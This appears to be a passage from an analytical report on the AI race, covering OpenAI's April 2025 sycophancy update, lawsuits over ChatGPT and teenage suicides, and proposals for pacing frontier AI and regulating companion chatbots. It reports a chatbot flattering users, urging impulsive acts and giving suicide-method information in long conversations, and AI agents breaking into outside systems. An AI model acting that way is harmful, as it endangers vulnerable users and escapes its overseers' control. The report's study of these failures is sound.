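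In its system card for GPT-4o, published that August, OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases seemed harmless but that the effects needed study over longer periods. It suggested that people who socialised with the model might need less human company, which could help the lonely but might damage healthy relationships. OpenAI had therefore recognised the risk before most users had the new voice. Its four-week trial with MIT was the kind of study OpenAI had called for, but GPT-4o had been in use for months by the time the results came out in 2025.

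### How an update made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality several times after the launch. One update, in April 2025, made the model much more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the failure in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* briefly describes the withdrawal. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the company trains and checks a chatbot.

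OpenAI first trains each update on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but users can also give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

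An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The order changes when users' ratings pass one third of the total weight, so a modest adjustment can reverse which kind of answer the training rewards.

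The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

OpenAI then put the finished update through its usual checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
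| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Included no release test for sycophancy |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

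The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, though none explicitly reported sycophancy and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, when the measurements looked good. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

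OpenAI's admissions about this episode are some of the best evidence on human-like design, because the company had little to gain from making them. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but neither the discussions nor the research had led to a test that could stop a release.

OpenAI does not blame a rival or a lack of time in either post. Users tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a longer trial that collected the same ratings would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

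The episode also partly supports iterative deployment, since OpenAI found the fault through real use and corrected it within days. But the company went from a small trial to all its users in about two days. If it had first released the update to, say, 5% of users for a week, it could have noticed the same complaints while far fewer people had the faulty version.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when users' ratings were good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It acknowledged that no launch is "small" when so many people use a chatbot for personal advice.

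### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested. Some missed the older model's help with creative writing, and others wrote about it as a friend they had lost. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, which led to more protests. OpenAI said that only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though given ChatGPT's size, that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

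These protests show that OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep GPT-4o's manner. They don't show that the model had harmed those users, because people also object when a company withdraws an ordinary product they like. In October 2025, when OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, Altman announced that a new version would behave more like "what people liked about 4o". He wrote that it would act like a friend if a user wanted this, but "not because we are usage-maxxing" (trying to maximise use). He said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental health concerns, had now reduced the serious problems and could safely relax most of the restrictions.

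### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August. Their lawyers at Edelson PC filed the fullest statement of their case, the *First Amended Complaint*, that October. Its claims about OpenAI's conduct are allegations unless OpenAI has admitted them elsewhere.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork, and by late autumn he was writing to it about his anxiety and loneliness. His parents say he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day by March 2025. They allege that its replies presented it as closer to him than his family, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign.

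The Raines attribute this to GPT-4o's design. Its memory was on by default and stored personal details. Its replies expressed care in the first person, validated what Adam wrote and often invited him to continue. They also allege that OpenAI could end dangerous conversations but never ended any of Adam's, even though ChatGPT routinely refused to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics.

Their lawyers connect this design to the race with Google. They allege that in spring 2024 Altman learned that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. They say he then moved GPT-4o's launch from later in the year to 13 May, reducing months of planned safety tests to one week. They also allege that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

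The Washington Post's article confirms the week in this account, but not the planned months, the connection with Google or Altman's personal decision. Edelson PC relies on press reports for the week, so its complaint does not independently confirm it. The lawyers also present several departures from OpenAI as evidence of a safety crisis over the launch. Jan Leike, who led a safety team, resigned days after the launch and complained that "shiny products" had taken priority. But Ilya Sutskever, whose departure they say the launch triggered, had been absent from the company since the previous November. William Saunders, another critic they quote, had resigned in February, three months before the launch.

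The complaint has stronger evidence about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. Edelson PC cites the GPT-5 system card, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent a single prompt. In conversations with several exchanges, its score fell to 73.5%. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. The longer tests may also have used harder questions, so the number of exchanges may not explain the whole difference. But a model that answers one question safely can still fail later in a conversation.

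OpenAI has admitted this general weakness. On the day the Raines sued, it published a post saying that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a crisis line at first but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards. OpenAI had learned this "over time", but the passage quoted in the complaint doesn't give a date. Microsoft had reported in 2023 that Bing's chatbot went wrong in long conversations, so developers had reason to test for the problem before GPT-4o's launch.

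### The guidance on conversations about self-harm

The Raines also argue that OpenAI weakened its rules to keep people talking. Their lawyers compare three versions of the company's guidance. The later two are versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave.

| Date | What the guidance said | What the Raines allege |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | This was a clear ban on discussing suicide or self-harm |
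| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but don't "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI dropped the ban five days before GPT-4o's launch to increase engagement |
| 12 February 2025 | Don't encourage or enable self-harm, and try to prevent imminent harm; self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content | OpenAI weakened the protection again, and Adam's use then rose sharply |

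OpenAI published these documents, so their wording is hardly in dispute, but OpenAI's motive is. The 2022 rule was narrower than the Raines allege. It covered content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm, and a person who wrote that they felt suicidal would not necessarily be asking for such content.

There is also a reasonable safety argument for the change, since someone in a crisis who gets only "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and have nobody else to talk to. But the instruction never to leave the conversation could make things worse if the model's safeguards weakened as the conversation went on.

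In September 2025, a group of clinicians proposed a different approach in an open letter that Edelson PC quotes. As soon as a user expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT would say that it was not human and could not give the support they needed, and would direct them to someone they trusted or a crisis line. This would avoid a bare refusal and remove the impression that a friend was listening.

The dates alone can't show whether the guidance affected Adam. A Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and publishing a new version doesn't by itself change a model already in use. The family would have to show that OpenAI trained or instructed GPT-4o to follow the new guidance, and that this changed its replies to Adam.

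### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told the chatbot he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before using it.

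OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around its warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Radio Royal quoted the filing, in which OpenAI's lawyers wrote that his own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" had caused or contributed to the death, to the extent that anything had caused it.

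The family's own complaint partly supports the point about earlier risk, because it quotes a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This makes it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT. But people with such a history are the users whom suicide safeguards should protect.

The 100 referrals are also compatible with the family's account, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI described a similar failure in August. It is also hard to call the use unforeseeable, since OpenAI's guidance had covered conversations about suicide since before GPT-4o's launch.

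### The coordinated cases in California

Other families and users brought similar suits against OpenAI. On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined 12 of them, including the Raines' case, into a coordinated proceeding called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). One judge can now manage the exchange of evidence and the shared legal questions. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, which had brought one of the other suits, opposed it. The order put all 12 cases on hold until the court system assigned a judge.

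The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In the petition for coordination, their lawyers, like the Raines, blamed the combination of memory, human-like manner, sycophancy and constant availability. The court found that the cases were complex and suitable for joint management, but it did not decide whether any of the allegations were true.

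Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the proceeding. On 4 August 2026, he approved a plaintiffs' leadership team of four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned that he would reorganise the team if its members failed to cooperate.

Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October and expects them to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family's lawyers allege that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If they can prove this, OpenAI can't rely on earlier risk factors as it has against the Raines. The other two plaintiffs survived what their lawyers describe as psychosis caused by ChatGPT.

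Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and his estate sued OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to stop or dismiss the suit because it overlapped with a state case about the killing. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal (2026). He was ruling on which court should hear the claims and did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

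The same month, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked and to give his chat logs to the woman who had sued. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that OpenAI had suspended the account a day before she filed the suit. Her lawyers say the company had refused for months to act.

OpenAI is also fighting a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026 it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

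### The suits by Florida and eight other states

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) reports that the state brought ten claims under consumer protection law and wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release.

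On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Arizona alleges ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends.

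OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for young people, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. According to the company, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or practical tasks, and on average they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it.

Those figures describe typical teenagers rather than those most at risk. If 1% of teenage users spent four hours a day with ChatGPT, they would add only 2.4 minutes to the daily average. OpenAI could answer the states better by publishing how many young people use ChatGPT for several hours a day and what they use it for.

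Unlike the families, the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because consumer protection cases are generally about whether a company misled people or treated them unfairly. A state would still have to show, for example, that OpenAI's public statements about safety were misleading when the company made them.

### The earlier cases against Character.AI

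The suits against Character.AI got further in court before they ended. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a chatbot that imitated a television character, according to his mother's complaint. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims against Character.AI and Google to continue. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reported that the judge accepted that the app could count as a product for a claim about defective design. Brittain (2025) reported that she also rejected, at that stage, the companies' argument that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. She dismissed one claim, for intentionally causing emotional distress. The judge was deciding only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle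 this and several similar cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. The ruling helps plaintiffs who blame ChatGPT's design, but it doesn't bind California's courts.

### What it would take to blame the race

To blame competition for a death like Adam Raine's, someone would have to establish each of these links:

| Link | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google's event led OpenAI to bring the launch forward | The dates, and the family's account of Altman's decision | Alleged |
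| The launch date shortened the safety tests | Employees' accounts and confirmation by OpenAI's representative | Largely admitted, but OpenAI says the week was enough |
| Longer tests would have found the fault, and OpenAI would have fixed it | Very little | Alleged |
| GPT-4o's design made long conversations more dangerous | Adam's conversations, the lower score in longer tests and OpenAI's statement about long exchanges | Partly admitted |
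| The conversations contributed to the death | The chat history, which the two sides interpret differently | Alleged by the family and denied by OpenAI |

No court has yet made a finding on any of these links. The coordinated proceeding could settle the first link, because OpenAI may have to hand over its internal schedules and emails. A plan for a later launch, followed by a message about Google's event, would be strong evidence for that link. If OpenAI had always planned to launch in mid-May, that part of the family's account would fail.

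The link between the short tests and the fault is the weakest. The shortened tests looked for catastrophic risks. Adam died 11 months after the launch, and OpenAI had changed the model several times by then, so he was not using the version it had tested in May 2024. The company had also had those months to notice the problem in real use. OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update of April 2025 13 days after his death, so that update can't have caused it. But the update shows that the company still had no release test for sycophancy, even when nobody was complaining about a shortage of time.

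OpenAI's more likely failure was testing for the wrong things. In a few days, testers could have simulated long conversations with a distressed teenager. Competition might explain why OpenAI didn't require such tests before release, if competing for users led it to pay more attention to ratings and engagement than to dependence. The Raines allege roughly this, but their claim is about the company's priorities over a year, and one hurried week can't prove it.

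Cause is also hard to establish because ChatGPT has so many users. In September 2025, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. This was a rough guess, but with so many users, many people who die by suicide will have used ChatGPT even if it has no effect on the suicide rate. A count of such deaths therefore can't show that ChatGPT causes them, or how many it prevents.

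OpenAI could get better evidence by checking whether signs of distress rose more among the small group that got the April 2025 update early than among other users. Deaths would be far too rare to compare this way, but signs of crisis in conversations might be common enough. Outsiders can't make this comparison without OpenAI's records.

The courts may never need to decide whether the race was to blame. Under strict product liability, the family has to prove that GPT-4o was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in Adam's death. It doesn't have to prove why OpenAI released a defective product, or that ChatGPT was the only cause. The week of testing matters more to the family's negligence claims, where a jury would decide whether a reasonably careful company would have tested GPT-4o differently or waited longer to release it.

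## Who could slow the race or change what it rewards?

A court can make a company pay only after its product has hurt someone. To make developers more careful beforehand, governments or the companies would have to change what a developer gains by hurrying. They have proposed several ways to do this, but most American proposals were still voluntary or unfinished in December 2026.

### Slowing down together

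On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024.

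Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explained that the signers wanted the means to slow development if it ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. A developer that agrees to wait needs a way to check that its rivals are waiting too, and building one takes time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem between two sides. OpenAI supported the letter and said, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to slow it.

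In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) argued that it was time to slow down, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction.

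On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a US law:

- **Risk assessment:** A company would assess a new frontier model's risks each time it began to train the model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside testing:** Government agencies or organisations they license would have to test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Outsiders with roughly the access of employees would check a company's safety work from within.
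- **A speed limit:** A significantly more capable model could not help to build future frontier models for a set period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
- **Pacing:** Companies would have to improve safety and security before going beyond certain levels of capability.

The government could also block the release, training or internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and is trying a 14-day waiting period.

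A compulsory waiting period would remove much of the reason to rush a model into research, because no company would fall behind its rivals by waiting. But Amodei's waiting period applies to using a model to build its successors, not to selling it. A company could still release a chatbot on the first day, so the wait alone wouldn't give anyone longer to test it before release.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long the plan would delay AI progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The group's model assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to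 five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next AI model by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The length of a pause is therefore a poor guide to how much it slows a company down.

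Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but considers them far too weak. The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough. It wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

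On the day Amodei published the second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different plan, with shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Neither company's plan had become law, and VandeHei and Allen described the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

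### What the companies would gain

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that only large companies can absorb. If an audit cost $10 million, for example, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half.

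Legislators can avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies, as California did for most of the duties in SB 53. The disagreement is then about where to set the threshold. In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill, reportedly written by Anthropic, that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The bill's threshold is a tenth of California's but matches the one in the European Union's AI Act. Because computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more companies each year unless someone updates it.

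Exempting small companies also carries risks because, as advocates of AI safety point out, small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

Suspicion of the companies extends beyond opponents of regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argued that Trump was foolish to reject regulation and that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. On the right, Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thought the companies had no need to capture rules they had come up with themselves.

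Whether a slowdown would protect the leader depends on which advances trigger it. If every company had to wait 60 days after each of its own advances, the gaps between them might stay roughly the same, which would suit the leader. If the wait applied only to models more capable than anything on the market, it would mainly hold back the leader and let the others catch up. Amodei's outline uses the phrase "significantly greater capabilities", which could lead to either result.

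Some of the plan would clearly cost Anthropic money or limit its freedom. Amodei wants the government to be able to stop the company's own training, and he opposes any weakening of the right to sue AI companies. A company that only wanted to keep out start-ups would not need to ask for this much. But proposing such rules is easier than following them, and a company could quietly turn many details of a draft bill to its advantage.

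Amodei also argues that a careful company can improve its rivals through what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as safety.

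Sacks answered Amodei's first essay more simply, saying that the companies were the frontier, so they could slow down and "stop pretending" that they needed permission (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented this as exposing a bluff. Sacks's answer has some force, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both briefly paused work without anyone's permission. But it doesn't address the argument that a company loses ground by slowing down alone.

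Companies that want to slow down together also risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need the government's support. Opponents see this as a request to rig the market. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) carried a demand that companies stop pretending antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel".

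Both sides have a point, because customers would wait longer for better models whether the motive was safety or profit. According to Saunders, Congress had by mid-September written the antitrust bill that the companies wanted, but the AI bill due for a vote that week was about the cost of electricity for data centres. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and said companies were responsible for making their products safe. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with each other.

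The White House chose voluntary promises instead. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check their controls, and to make a board committee responsible for fixing faults, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord covers training as well as release, and mentions hacking and biological and chemical threats. It creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

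Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it "a start". On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. An internal team can't do much if managers are free to ignore it, so the outside auditors and board committees are the more valuable part of the accord. They would be even more valuable if companies had to publish the auditors' findings.

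### Making companies test

The Trump administration has moved towards testing more slowly than its actions against particular models suggest. On his first day in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that restored part of that policy on a voluntary basis, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

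Under the new order, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using secret tests of their hacking abilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before showing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after the industry and Sacks objected. The final order rules out any compulsory licence or approval. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the administration still refuses to hold back the industry with "overly burdensome regulation".

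A voluntary scheme can make the incentives worse. The consultant Craig McDonogh argued that companies which already test carefully would take part and others could decline without consequences. A careful company would then release a month later, giving its rival a month's lead. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expected the leading American developers to join anyway, if only to prevent stricter rules. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, criticised the executive order for what it still allowed companies to release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

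Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, and later that month it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Developers therefore know that refusing to cooperate could hurt them more than a 30-day review would. That pressure may work, but a company can't plan around it, and officials who decide case by case can treat rivals differently. Both companies want a standard procedure, which would make it easier to tell whether everyone had waited equally long. The order concerns hacking, so a model could pass the review and still have every fault of human-like design.

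California and New York have passed binding laws on frontier models, but neither law sets a minimum time for testing. New York's takes effect in January 2027. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its law, SB 53. That is small compared with the value of an early release to a company with a billion users, so the risk of embarrassment probably matters more than the fine.

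Congress or the president could also try to override these laws. In June, a bipartisan draft would have created a federal framework and temporarily set aside some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The administration had published its own proposal for national rules in March. A single federal standard would spare companies from following different rules in each state. A strict one would bind every competitor, but a weak one would lower the minimum that California and New York have set. Amodei therefore wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models but is open to federal rules replacing state ones on child safety, which could affect laws on companion chatbots.

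The European Union has the strongest testing rules. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers its models there, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, which could easily exceed what it earns by releasing a model a few weeks early. The Commission can compare a company's testing with the code of practice, which calls for 20 business days for most tests. It is not yet clear whether the Commission will use its powers.

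International promises are much looser. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. A company that signed could still decide that a particular test wasn't appropriate. Hassabis has since supported a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

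### Rules on human-like design

Legislators have been quicker to regulate companion chatbots, perhaps because the harm is easier to picture and the rules cost developers less. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a companion | A chatbot that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations | A system that simulates a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue |
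| Disclosure | Tell users it is AI if a reasonable person could think it was human | Tell users it is not human at the start and at least every three hours of continued use |
| Crisis protocol | Prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services and publish the protocol | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services |
| Minors | Remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human; take steps against sexually explicit material | No separate limits |
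| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

The protocols are the most useful part of both laws. Neither law lets a company run a companion chatbot without preparing for suicidal users, so a rival can't gain by skipping that work. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which should give researchers figures they now lack. But a protocol can still fail in a long conversation, as OpenAI has admitted ChatGPT's safeguards can.

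Most people who chat with a companion already know without the reminders that it is a machine, and they may become attached to it anyway, as participants did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A reminder after three hours also comes late for someone who uses a chatbot for an hour every evening. Reminders may help people who are losing touch with reality, but nobody has shown that they prevent dependence.

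Neither California nor New York forbids chatbots from flattering users, although flattery is the trait with the strongest evidence against it. An earlier version of California's bill would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines also use to keep people playing, but legislators removed that provision. New York's definition may not cover an assistant that remembers its users but never asks unprompted questions about their feelings, so it gives companies a reason to drop those questions but not to reduce flattery.

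Stricter proposals would keep minors away from companion chatbots. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. He feared it might amount to a total ban on young people using such products. In October 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would have banned AI companions for minors, required companies to verify every user's age and required chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they weren't human.

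A ban on AI companions for minors would remove companies' incentive to compete for teenagers by making companions more affectionate. It would also take companions away from teenagers who benefit from them, and adults would have to prove their age, often by handing over identity documents. Some teenagers would probably turn to open-weight models, which run without an operator to check their age.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, a provider could not design its service to replace human company or make users dependent. It would have to watch for signs of dependence or extreme emotion and intervene, and a human would have to take over if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. Users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and minors would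 need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment.

This approach fits the evidence better than a notice that the chatbot is a machine. It could also reward a company for finding out whether its users are becoming dependent. But it reduces users' privacy, because a company can't look for distress without analysing people's most personal conversations, and in China the state may be able to see the results. American legislators could ask for less intrusive evidence, such as a trial with volunteers before a company introduces a new feature.

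The European Union's AI Act also governs some design choices. It requires providers to make clear that people are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, and it bans purposefully manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that begs a lonely user not to leave might break that ban, but a regulator would have to prove both manipulation and harm.

### Making harm expensive

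Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. If companies had to pay for the damage their models caused, each could decide how much testing was worthwhile. No official would have to set a number of days of testing, and the law would apply to small and large companies alike.

An example with invented numbers shows when this would work. Suppose a company would earn an extra $200 million by skipping tests and releasing a model a month early, and that those tests would cut the chance of a $20 billion disaster from 3% to 1%. The tests would reduce the expected damage by 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million. A company that expected to pay for all the damage would therefore wait.

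Now suppose the victims had only a one-in-four chance of winning in court. The tests would save the company only $100 million on average, so it would release early. The result would be the same if the victims were certain to win but the company had only $5 billion to pay them. In both cases, releasing early would make commercial sense for the company but be bad for everyone else. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters and for harms whose cause is hard to prove, such as emotional dependence.

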